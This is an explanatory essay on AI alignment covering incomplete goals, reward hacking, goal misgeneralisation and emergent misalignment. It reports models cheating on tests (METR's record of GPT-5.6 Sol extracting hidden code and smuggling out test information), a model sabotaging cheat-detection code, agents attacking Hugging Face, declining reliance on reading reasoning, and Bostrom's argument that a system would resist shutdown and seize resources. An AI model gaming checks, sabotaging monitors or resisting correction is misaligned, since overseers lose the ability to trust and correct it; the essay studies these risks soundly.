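Their example is a website that recommends articles and videos. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The designer's goal is the sum of four numbers, one for each of these, and limited resources keep the sum of their squares from exceeding 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designer rewards the machine only for revenue and engagement.

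Suppose diversity and well-being start at 7 each and the two rewarded attributes start at 1 each, for a total of 16. If the machine shifts resources evenly from the first pair to the second, the total rises to 20, when all four attributes stand at 5, and then falls to about 14 as diversity and well-being reach zero. Rewarding a different pair would not have helped, because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair and each one eventually left the designer worse off than at the start.

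They prove that if the machine's optimisation settles down at all, every attribute that the goal omits ends at its lowest possible value. That might be tolerable, so they also work out when it isn't. Write $C(s) \le 0$ for the states $s$ of the world that are physically possible, and $U(s)$ for how good a state is for people. The main condition is that the set

$$\{\, s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ U(s) \ge u \,\}$$

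is compact for every level $u$. Loosely, this means that if you push the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or bad. Steadily diminishing returns to every attribute are enough to guarantee it, given some technical assumptions. The other condition is that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. If both hold, then a machine that keeps optimising any fixed, incomplete goal will eventually bring $U$ down to $u$ or below, however low a $u$ you choose.

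How bad the outcome gets therefore depends on how far the omitted attribute can fall. In the city with 100 doctors, $y$ can't go below zero, so the value stops at zero too. The theorem describes where optimisation ends up, so a machine could still do good for years first. It also assumes that nobody changes the goal.

That last assumption is the easiest to drop. Someone who checked when the doctors stood at 50 and 50 could stop the machine. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people who check regularly, and each time reward whichever attributes currently matter most, can get steady improvement from a series of incomplete goals. This works only if the machine destroys nothing except in exchange for something included in its goal. Without that restriction, it might give up a vast amount of some omitted attribute for a tiny gain, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off at once.

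The machine also has to change the world slowly compared with how fast people react, and it must not interfere with their ability to change its goal. This is close to Wiener's condition about interruption, and a superintelligence seems the system least likely to meet it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider another remedy, in which the machine leaves unchanged everything its goal does not mention. But then the machine has to identify those things, and there are presumably a great many.

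### How much a designer would have to say

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to calculate how much a designer would have to say to fix an incomplete goal by making it longer, and conclude that it is far too much.

Their model has two scoring rules. The *true reward* $r^*$ gives every possible outcome a score between −1 and 1 according to how much the designer wants it. The designer can't write this rule down in full, so the machine uses a *proxy reward* $\hat r$, which is the specified goal in numerical form. Both rules are consequentialist, meaning the score depends only on the outcome and not on how the machine reached it. Designers like such rules because they let them reward a machine for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it themselves.

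The designer must choose a proxy reward in advance. The machine then picks the plan with the highest expected proxy reward, using thorough knowledge of its environment that the designer did not have.

Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe by comparing the result with two baselines. One is the *contemporary value* $V_0$, the highest average true reward a plan can achieve without using any information about the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there. This helps nobody, but the world carries on as before.

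The other baseline is the *primordial value* $\overline V$, the value that results when a fully capable machine maximises a scoring rule unrelated to what the designer wants, such as the output of a random network. The machine rearranges the world to suit that rule, and the result may look nothing like the world people know. Marklund and colleagues have in mind cases where $\overline V$ is close to zero and $V_0$ is well above it, so a score of zero on their scale is closer to ruin than to neutrality.

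A catastrophe here means an average true reward below some threshold $V^\dagger$ that lies between these baselines. This definition is broader than the everyday one, because with a threshold close to $V_0$ it would include results only somewhat worse than leaving the machine untrained.

In one example from Marklund and colleagues, an electricity company has an AI agent maintain the software that runs its grid. An untrained agent would struggle to get a single change accepted, so the grid would be safe from it. A very capable agent gets a proxy reward for keeping outages low and passing simulated safety tests. Since most outages are protective shutdowns, it loosens the safety limits that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass, leaving the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout. The company could forbid both tricks once it knew about them, as Bostrom's programmers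 could forbid facial paralysis. Marklund and colleagues agree that designers can usually patch any particular failure, but think there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

Their main theorem puts a number on this. The mutual information $I(r^*; \hat r)$ measures, in bits, how much the proxy reveals about the true reward. A designer who supplies $k$ bits of ratings, rules or examples can't convey more than $k$ bits this way. If the machine is to avoid catastrophe, then

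$$I(r^*; \hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(V^\dagger \,\Vert\, \overline V + \overline\sigma/2\right),$$

where $\overline\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward in the primordial case, and

$$d_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\Vert\, q) = p \log_2 \frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

The KL factor (named after Kullback and Leibler) grows with the number of bits it takes to pick out a safe outcome. Each outcome has some chance that a capable machine could bring it about if it tried, and the *attainability* $p_{\text{att}}$ is the highest of these chances. Dividing by $p_{\text{att}}$ accounts for the designer not knowing what will be possible. For example, if you send a friend to a shop and each dish you like has a one-in-ten chance of being available, you need to name about ten dishes.

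Marklund and colleagues prove a simplified version for a toy world in which every outcome is either safe, with a true reward of 1, or unsafe, with a reward of 0. They leave the quantities as letters, but it helps to put in numbers. Say that one outcome in a thousand is safe, so that $\overline V = 0.001$, that each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, and that the machine must reach a safe outcome at least half the time. The toy version leaves out the $\overline\sigma$ term, so the KL factor is

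$$0.5 \log_2 \frac{0.5}{0.001} + 0.5 \log_2 \frac{0.5}{0.999} \approx 4.48 - 0.50 = 3.98 \text{ bits}.$$

Multiplying by a million gives about four million bits, or half a megabyte. (With the $\overline\sigma$ term, the factor is about 2 bits and the total is a quarter of a megabyte.) Half a megabyte is roughly the size of a plain-text novel, and any company could easily supply that much. The bound is only a minimum, so half a megabyte might not be enough, but with these numbers the theorem does not show that specifying a safe goal is impractical.

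The total would be prohibitive only if safe outcomes were vastly rarer. Making them a thousand times rarer roughly doubles it, from half a megabyte to just over one, because the KL factor depends on a logarithm and rises from about 4 bits to about 9.

Marklund and colleagues consider much larger numbers. In the grid example, an outcome is the complete record of everything the agent will observe, and they suggest that specifying just one might take terabytes. Specifying millions or billions of alternatives, in case the first choice is unattainable, would then take millions or billions of terabytes. For the KL factor alone to reach one terabyte, with a threshold of 0.5, the proportion of safe outcomes would have to be about one in $2^{16{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}$. That proportion is more plausible than it looks, because almost every possible terabyte of data is meaningless noise.

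### Whether human values are that hard to describe

The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that the designer approves of one outcome gives no information about any other. Two years of safe operation on the grid might be identical except that in one of them a technician logs in a minute later. Anyone who approved of one year would approve of the other, but in the model the second year's reward is independent of the first's. Under that assumption a designer can't use a general rule such as "keep the power on", because the good outcomes follow no pattern that a rule could describe.

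Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second theorem that relaxes it. They sort outcomes into groups and assign each group a single reward, independent of the other groups' rewards. The bound keeps its form, but $p_{\text{att}}$ is now the chance of reaching at least one outcome in a group. They argue that this needn't help much, because if similar outcomes are either all attainable or all unattainable, a group is no easier to reach than any one of its members.

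That step seems doubtful to me. Suppose instead that each outcome has its own independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, and that a group contains ten million outcomes. The chance of reaching at least one of them is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{10^7} \approx 0.99995,$$

so the designer needs about one group where the original theorem called for a million outcomes. Real cases presumably lie somewhere between these extremes, because similar outcomes share some obstacles. But "the grid runs safely all year" covers an enormous number of different years, and a very capable machine should usually be able to bring about one of them.

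Grouping also limits how rare safety can be. If people's approval depended on 100 yes-or-no questions about an outcome, there would be $2^{100}$ groups. Safe groups could hardly be rarer than one in $2^{100}$, because then there would probably be none. The KL factor would therefore be about 49 bits at most, and even with a million alternatives, the designer would have to supply only about 6 megabytes. The total would be prohibitive only if human values depended on a huge number of separate considerations with no pattern connecting them.

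Yudkowsky's idea of the *fragility of value* might support this. In a passage that IEET quotes, he argues that dialling nine of the ten digits of his phone number correctly does not connect you to someone 90% similar to him. Similarly, an alien species that shared nearly all our values but was much less prone to boredom might spend most of its resources replaying one perfect experience with slightly different colours. If he is right, two futures can look very similar to a careless designer but differ greatly in value.

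A phone number is fragile, because one wrong digit reaches the wrong person, but it is also short. Ten digits carry only about 33 bits. If a goal is fragile, small mistakes in it do serious harm, which is a good reason to fear that designers will get it wrong, but this does not mean that the right goal would take too long to state.

Human values also seem to have a lot of pattern. A nurse who has never seen a particular emergency can usually tell which of two outcomes would be worse. Designers also do not have to specify everything by hand. If a proxy comes from a network that has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing, whatever that writing reveals about people's values should count towards the information the proxy needs. However, the patterns are clearest in familiar situations, and a superintelligence could bring about outcomes that nobody has had to judge before. For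 example, people may disagree, or have no opinion, about whether it is wrong to delete one of two identical uploaded minds.

I therefore think the theorem is correct but its application to human values is unproven. Marklund and colleagues also caution that developers often train today's systems for a limited time and then fix the parameters, so these systems are not explicitly maximising a consequentialist objective when in use. The paper leaves to later research whether they might behave as if they were.

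### Why limited optimisation can help

The same model has a more encouraging result, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law. They consider a machine that weighs the proxy reward against staying close to harmless behaviour. Let $P_0$ be a random choice among the best of the uninformed plans, such as the robot's various ways of falling over. The machine chooses a distribution $P$ over plans to maximise

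$$\lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{P}[\hat r] - d_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\Vert\, P_0).$$

The number $\lambda$ is the optimisation pressure. At zero the machine follows $P_0$, and as $\lambda$ grows it gives more weight to the proxy and less to staying close to $P_0$. The theorem shows that, however few bits the designer can convey, the machine does better than $V_0$ for some proxy and some pressure above zero. This requires only that some of the harmless plans sometimes turn out better than others.

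In the city with 100 doctors, a machine that could move only 30 of them would have produced the best possible arrangement, even though the same goal ruins the city when the machine can move 80. But someone who could see only the number of cancer doctors couldn't tell that 30 was the place to stop. The theorem likewise proves that a good combination of proxy and pressure exists, without showing how to find it or how much better the result would be.

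Developers already limit optimisation in rough ways, such as penalising a model for straying too far from its pretrained version or stopping training early. Marklund and colleagues point out that this also limits how much value the system can produce, which is a serious drawback if people build a superintelligence to do things they can't. They would like to see research on machines that keep learning what people want while operating, but their theorems don't cover that case.

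### How often current models exploit their goals

Most of the recent evidence comes from programming, because developers can score programs automatically. A model earns its reward when its program passes a set of tests, so it can do well by writing a good program or by finding out which outputs will pass the tests.

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave leading models programming problems in an environment secured so that the answers could not leak. Nearly every model looked for them anyway. Models searched the project's history for the official fix, then the underlying database that stores that history, and then the rest of the computer for hidden tests or a newer copy of the code. They did this mostly on the hardest problems, and some models searched more often and more persistently than others.

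Gui regards the behaviour as a shortcut that models learned because answers did leak in their training environments. If so, better training environments might remove much of it. The results fit this explanation, but they would also fit a model that works out afresh, whenever it gets stuck, that an answer might be available somewhere.

METR ran into the problem when it tried to measure the abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that also ran some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In June 2026, METR reported that it had detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task rules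 out. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to smuggle out information about the hidden tests.

METR's estimate of Sol's ability depends enormously on what one does with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
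| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far outside the range where METR trusts its tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* likens the results to a person weighing 130 pounds barefoot and over 3,000 in boots, who should suspect the scale. METR concluded from other evidence that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals at software and research tasks. That evidence included test scores from OpenAI, which also had the right to review METR's post before publication.

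These findings don't establish a general rate of reward hacking. METR notes that the prompts and wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so a rate from one test may not apply to another. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) describes current methods of measurement as underdeveloped, partly because researchers often rely on a language model to judge whether an agent cheated. It seems safe to say that leading models often try to cheat on hard programming tasks, but any percentage would be much less certain.

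The evidence also reveals little about catastrophe. Marklund and colleagues note that most known examples of reward hacking are benign, though the attack on Hugging Face shows that cheating on a test can harm outsiders. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that we can't infer how likely human extinction is from the fact that badly specified goals can make a system fail.

A model that is caught cheating less often may have learned to avoid detection. For this reason, METR might become more worried if a future model showed much less of this behaviour than Sol. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved fairly openly, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. Goodhart's law applies to developers here as well, because they can count only the cheating they detect. If they train a model until that count reaches zero, the result may be an honest model or one that hides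 its cheating better.

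## Understanding an instruction and wanting to follow it

King Midas had his wish granted literally, as did the people in Bostrom's story whose faces were paralysed into grins. Many readers object that the machine in stories like Bostrom's must be both brilliant and stupid. A machine clever enough to control every face on Earth would surely know that its programmers wanted it to make people smile by telling jokes.

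Loosemore (2014) makes this objection at length in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*. The nanny is a machine that has the goal of maximising human pleasure and puts everyone on a dopamine drip. He argues that any advanced reasoning system would know that its reasoning can go wrong, because its abstract concepts have vague boundaries, its probabilities contain errors, and it has to cut its searches short. Suppose the programmers tell the nanny that the drip plan violates everything they intended, so its design must be faulty. A machine that knew it was fallible would have to take this seriously, because carrying on regardless would mean treating its conclusions as beyond question, which contradicts what it knows about itself. Loosemore expects such a machine to notice the contradiction and redesign itself to be safe.

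He also thinks the stories assume a machine that reasons from explicit propositions, one of which states its goal. A mind could instead balance many weak constraints, so that no single badly worded goal could control its behavior. He wrote that nobody had built a generally intelligent machine of the first kind, but that about seven billion human minds already worked the second way.

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, the psychologist Steven Pinker calls the scenarios "self-refuting". He argues that they require people gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it, and an AI that can rewire brains but makes elementary mistakes about what people mean. In his view, working out what a speaker means in context is part of intelligence, so it isn't a separate feature that engineers could forget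 to install.

In *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* (2019), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell responds to Russell's example of a climate control system that restores carbon dioxide to its preindustrial level by getting rid of the humans. She argues that general intelligence cannot exist without common sense, values and social judgement. In her view, a generally intelligent machine's goals would develop with the rest of its mind as it lived in human society, rather than being inserted by someone. She admits that she can't prove this.

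### Knowing what people want and wanting it

The usual reply is that a machine can know what people want without caring about it. A good swindler understands his victim's hopes and uses them to take her money. Biologists have known for over a century that natural selection favours leaving descendants, but few try to have as many children as possible. Similarly, a machine trying to maximise smiles by paralysing people's faces could predict exactly how its programmers would object, and might use the prediction only to stop them from interfering.

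This answers most of Loosemore's argument. The programmers' protest gives the nanny excellent evidence about what they meant, but very little about whether the drip would raise the quantity it pursues. It can accept that it is fallible, recheck its calculations, agree that its designers made a mistake, and still go ahead without contradicting itself. Loosemore sees that the scenarios only make sense if the machine's answer to the programmers is "I don't care", which he finds absurd but the people he is criticising consider the danger.

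Pinker himself supplies the main premise of the reply earlier in the same essay, when he dismisses the fear that clever machines would want to rule us because "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." But if goals are separate from intelligence, then intelligence ensures only that a machine *can* work out what a speaker meant. Mitchell avoids this problem by denying that goals and intelligence are separate. Her claim is then about how minds develop, and she has to account for people who understand others extremely well but have little regard for them.

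There is a mathematical reason to expect that an agent can learn accurate knowledge without learning the intended goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) cites a proof by Richens and Everitt that an agent which is robustly capable in an environment must have learned how causes and effects work there. The proof takes the agent's goal as given, so it does not show that a capable agent will have the goal its training was meant to teach. Similarly, a driver needs accurate beliefs about the roads wherever he is going, and those beliefs help him even if he is heading to the wrong town.

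An older version of the reply included a point about timing that applies less well to language models. If programmers had to write a goal into a simple early program, they could not get help from the far more intelligent system it would later become. They would have to write even "do what we mean" as code, though they could not define it and the program could not understand it. Language models, however, already have concepts such as honesty by the time developers start to shape their conduct, so nobody has to define those concepts in code, but developers still have to make the system act on them.

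Leading models understand most ordinary instructions, including much that the speaker leaves out, so the objection has held up well as a claim about comprehension. Loosemore was also right to doubt that the first broadly capable machines would be rigid logic engines. But the objection has held up badly as a claim about safety, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that the attack was unethical and went ahead. People who disagree about the danger now mostly have to argue about what training makes a system want.

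### How a correct reward can teach the wrong goal

A system sometimes learns the wrong goal because its developers rewarded the wrong thing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this goal misspecification, and describes an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. Even if the reward is flawless, a system can draw the wrong general lesson from its training, which the report calls goal misgeneralisation. The system stays competent in new situations but pursues a different goal from the one its training was meant to teach.

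The best-known demonstration uses a video game called CoinRun. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent that starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for getting the coin, which was exactly what the researchers wanted the agent to do. In every training level, however, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. When they moved it elsewhere, the agent still handled the enemies and obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

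The reward could not have prevented this. Let $R$ be a rule that pays 10 points for touching the coin, and $R'$ a rule that pays 10 points for reaching the end of the level. In the training levels, every attempt $\tau$ gets the same score from both, so

$$R(\tau) = R'(\tau) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R'],$$

where $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction in which the algorithm adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$. Imagine one team that wants a coin collector and another that wants a runner. If they start from the same random numbers, their computers will carry out the same calculations and produce the same network. What each team had in mind makes no difference, because nothing in the training depends on it.

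Which goal the agent learns therefore depends on other things, such as which is easier for the network to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect proxies to be easier in many cases, because they use simpler features or give the agent feedback more often. They also tested whether the agent was heading for the wall beside the coin, but "move right" fitted its behaviour better.

This kind of failure can be hard to spot from a score. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels still got 59.13% of the coins after the researchers moved them. It was probably collecting most of them because they were in its way, though someone who saw only the score might think it had a moderate interest in coins. A baseline agent got 55.50%, and the paper suggests that the trained agent may have done slightly better just because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava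 and getting stuck.

Pinker would presumably say that sensible engineers test for such problems and fix them, and this one was easy to fix. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became far more likely to go for it. But engineers can only do this if they know what to vary. In another experiment, the researchers trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time. Its training gave it no way to tell whether the colour or the shape mattered. A person given the same training would also have had to guess, so a learner can misgeneralise without thinking in an alien way.

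An agent can also learn to pursue a means as if it were the goal. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth picking up. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although half of the keys were now useless.

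### Why competence can make it worse

An agent that breaks down in an unfamiliar situation usually does less damage than one that keeps working towards the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order. In training, an expert bot visited the spheres correctly and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they replaced the expert with a bot that always chose a wrong order, the agent skilfully avoided the obstacles and kept following the bot, even though it could observe the penalties it was receiving. It scored much worse than if it had stood still.

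The paper's definition is met if the agent could have achieved the intended goal in the new setting but its behaviour there fits some other goal. The paper does not claim that the agent had an inner wish to follow bots.

In another of their experiments, nobody changed the environment. An agent earned rewards for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. While the agent was clumsy, getting better at chopping always increased its reward, so improvement served both the goal of chopping sustainably and the goal of chopping as fast as possible. Once it became good enough to clear the forest, it did so, and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to chop sustainably. In a version where trees could not grow back from bare ground, it drove them extinct and could not recover.

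This seems a better model than CoinRun of what might happen with a superintelligence. As the agent became more skilled, its skill took it out of the conditions in which its lesson had worked, while it was still learning from a correct reward. Developing a system gradually and testing it at each stage, as Pinker recommends, is a good precaution if people can recover from a failure at the next stage, which they could not have done in the second forest.

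### Wrong lessons in language models

The evidence for goal misgeneralisation in this strict sense is thinner for language models. Shah and colleagues showed Gopher, a large DeepMind model, ten example dialogues about evaluating expressions such as $x + y - 3$. In each, the model asked the user for the two unknown values and then gave the answer. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns well. But when the user asked for the value of $6 + 2$, which has none, it replied "What's 6?"

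The prompt included a written instruction to give the answer once Gopher had all the values, and Gopher could do the sum. But the examples in the prompt all fitted the rule "ask at least one question first", and Gopher followed that rule instead. It picked up the rule from a few examples in a prompt, with no change to its parameters, so the result is only modest evidence about what training does.

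Later work has tried to predict how goals will generalise. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents in more than 100 ways and tested each in over 250 unfamiliar environments. According to the paper, researchers know comparatively little about how a sequence of training stages shapes what an agent does in a new setting. This gap matters because developers train language models in stages and want to know how the last stage affects the dispositions that the earlier ones produced.

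Two studies of language models have found that a late stage of training can have surprisingly large effects. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), which appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in *Nature* in January 2026, describes the first. Researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 programming tasks. In each example, a user asked for help and the reply was code with a security flaw, without any comment or warning. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks.

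The extra training also changed the model's behavior in ways unrelated to programming. A model trained like this might tell a bored user to look through the medicine cabinet for expired pills, or suggest a hitman to someone who was tired of her husband. When asked for philosophical thoughts about AI, one answered that AIs should enslave humans. On a set of selected questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, compared with 0% before the extra training. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment*.

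They then varied the training to find the cause. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training a model to comply with harmful requests. The same insecure code also had no such effect when the user in the examples had asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security. Betley and colleagues suggest that the intention implied by the training examples matters as well as their content.

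Anthropic's November 2025 paper "Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL" reported a similar effect from cheating. The researchers taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tests, then used reinforcement learning to train it on some of the company's real coding tasks, which they knew allowed such cheats. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to cooperate with malicious users and to reason about harmful goals of its own. When asked to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the code about 12% of the time. Further safety training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

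The researchers also changed the instructions for the training tasks. With instructions that allowed cheating in this setting, the model still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The reward and the cheating were the same either way, so the model seems to have learned less about itself from cheating when it was allowed.

### Whether the change looks alien

One possible explanation for both results is that a model takes its training examples as evidence about what kind of character it is supposed to be, having learned from human writing which traits go together. Someone who slips a security hole into a stranger's program is probably malicious or reckless, while someone who writes one for a teacher who asked for it is just being helpful. The persona selection model would predict something like this, and on this reading the generalisation closely resembles how people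 judge character.

The details are less familiar, since a programmer who does shoddy work does not usually start recommending murder to strangers. In one of Betley and colleagues' experiments, the extra training contained only number sequences generated by a model instructed to be evil. The sequences often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, and the model trained on them also became misaligned. The effect was stronger when a question looked like the training examples. Few people's morals depend on the format they write in, but models trained on insecure code gave more bad answers when they had to reply in the format of a computer program.

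Another possible explanation, though it can only be part of it, is that the extra training damages what the model learned about behaving well. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) says in its subtitle that narrow training "erodes" safety alignment. But Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a model that had only been pretrained. That model had no safety training to erode, yet it gave misaligned answers at a higher rate than the version with safety training.

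Emergent misalignment is probably best seen as a change that people can understand but did not expect. This is somewhat reassuring, because explaining the change in terms of the model's character suggested changing the instructions, which helped. But it gives less reassurance to anyone who hopes that human-like minds will be easy to predict, since Betley and colleagues had expected the model to learn only the narrow task.

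The result also differs from CoinRun, where the agent competently pursued a single goal. Betley and colleagues describe the bad behaviour in their models as diffuse and not directed at a goal. A model that praises Nazis to one user and answers the next user's question about dinner normally is not carrying out a plan. Anthropic's model came closer to having a plan, because its sabotage would have made its cheating harder to detect.

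### Goal alignment and value alignment

Pachocki's distinction between goal alignment (trying to accomplish what someone asks) and value alignment (holding to good principles) helps show what the objectors got right. For Pachocki, goal alignment includes trying to understand what the person is after. He adds that the boundary with value alignment is blurry, because truly caring about somebody's goal means working out the intentions and values behind it. A system that cared in this way would behave much as Loosemore and Pinker expect, and would ask about the drip before installing one.

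A system that follows instructions also needs good values when the instructions come from someone who wants to do harm. Pachocki wants it to keep those values whether or not it believes people are supervising it. The model trained on insecure code shows that a system can have goal alignment without value alignment. It did the narrow task it had been trained for, but its conduct got worse outside that task.

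The experiments also help explain the weaknesses Pachocki sees in the two main alignment training methods. Rewarding good conduct has the same problem that appeared in CoinRun. A system that has learned "never break into other people's computers" earns the same score as one that has learned "never break into other people's computers in situations like these" until a different situation comes up.

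The other method is to give a model good dispositions through well-chosen text. Emergent misalignment is indirect evidence that this can work, because it shows that a small amount of text can shift a model's conduct across many subjects. It also suggests that the shift is easy to reverse. Later training on very hard objectives can damage these dispositions. Pachocki describes this damage as motivated reasoning, in which the model keeps its well-meaning thoughts but distorts them to fit the objective. He thinks recent security incidents involving another company's model probably included an example, though he does not present the evidence.

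A better understanding of instructions would not fix either weakness. It might make the second worse, because a system that understands its principles in detail can find more ways around them.

Pachocki says that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but his essay gives no measurements. He thinks the ability to check whether a system is aligned is arguably more important at present than methods for aligning it. OpenAI's main approach is to read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. The company tries not to reward or punish this reasoning, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide a bad aim there. If a CoinRun agent could write out its reasoning, it might mention that it was heading for the end of the level, and its developers could learn this without moving the coin.

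According to Pachocki, OpenAI can rely less and less on reading its models' reasoning. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing any of it down.

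## Why a harmless-looking goal could lead to great harm

The CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal, and the worst it could do was miss some coins. Many goals that a system might learn by accident sound just as harmless. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the best-known argument that a superintelligence with such a goal could do far more harm. The argument combines a claim about which goals an intelligent system can have with a claim about how it would pursue them.

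### Almost any goal, but the same few means

The *orthogonality thesis* is Bostrom's claim that a system's intelligence places almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal can be. One of his examples is a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Becoming better at physics or planning would help it count, but would not lead it to judge the goal pointless.

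Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He grants that a very simple system might not have the memory for complicated goals, and that an intelligent system with a strong desire to be stupid might not remain intelligent for long. His thesis is about what is possible, so it does not imply that anyone could easily give a superintelligence the goal they chose. Bostrom thought that counting grains of sand would be an easier goal to build in than human values, but he wrote this years before language models learned from human writing.

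Bostrom expects many intelligent agents to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, because achieving these would raise an agent's chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He calls this the *instrumental convergence thesis* and discusses five such goals: staying in existence, keeping one's present final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. All five would be useful to a system whose goal is to count grains of sand. If somebody switches it off or gives it the goal of counting shells instead, the sand goes uncounted, while better sensors and more computers would make the count more reliable.

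The sand counter does not need a human-like urge to survive or own things. Bostrom points out that most people have no drive to fill out a tax return, but they do it because failing to would interfere with nearly everything else they want.

He also gives exceptions. An agent might change its own final goals so that others can trust its promises. Intelligence is also not always worth the resources it requires. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its brain. Expansion may not be worthwhile for agents that can't easily gather resources or that have rivals of similar strength. Even where the thesis holds, it predicts what an agent will seek but not how it will seek it.

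### From the wrong goal to resisting control

The full argument needs more than the two theses:

1. A system has a final goal that differs from what people intended, and that it can still advance in the future.
2. It plans, choosing actions by how far they advance that goal.
3. More resources would advance the goal, and being switched off or altered would set it back.
4. The system recognises this, and nothing else it cares about outweighs it.
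5. It is capable enough to take the resources and prevent the interference at little cost to itself.
6. It therefore takes things that people need and stops them from correcting it.

A system could satisfy the first four premises and still behave well for years. Bostrom notes that cooperating with people may be the best way to pursue a strange goal while people are powerful. If the system later found that it could calculate more digits of pi by destroying humanity, it would change its behaviour at once in pursuit of the same goal. Good behaviour while a system is weak is therefore poor evidence that the fourth premise is false.

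The argument assumes that the system lacks the other concerns that stop most people from going to extreme lengths to achieve a goal. The system doesn't have to think in an alien way, since a ruthless human with the same goal and abilities would also satisfy the premises.

In his later book, *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls one possible result *infrastructure profusion*. An agent turns large parts of the reachable universe into equipment for its goal and harms people as a side effect. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2019) recalls an example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which a machine told to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, turns the planet and everyone on it into computing hardware. The machine could produce exactly the proof its designers asked for, and the harm would come from how it did so. This differs from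 perverse instantiation, where the achieved goal is itself the disaster, as with the paralysed smiles.

Giving a machine a more modest goal may not prevent harm. Bostrom considers a machine whose goal is to make just 32 paperclips. Afterwards, it can keep checking that there really are 32, and build more equipment to do so. Each check is worth less than the last, but if the machine gives up nothing it values by checking, it has no reason to stop. A machine whose goal concerned only one small region of space could likewise use resources from everywhere else to defend that region. With self-copying spacecraft, it would have to build only the first one.

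### The filled cauldron

In *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, Soares (2017) explains the same problem with a scene from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the workshop. Suppose that the broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 otherwise, and that it acts to maximize its expected score. Filling a second cauldron would not raise its score, so the goal looks limited.

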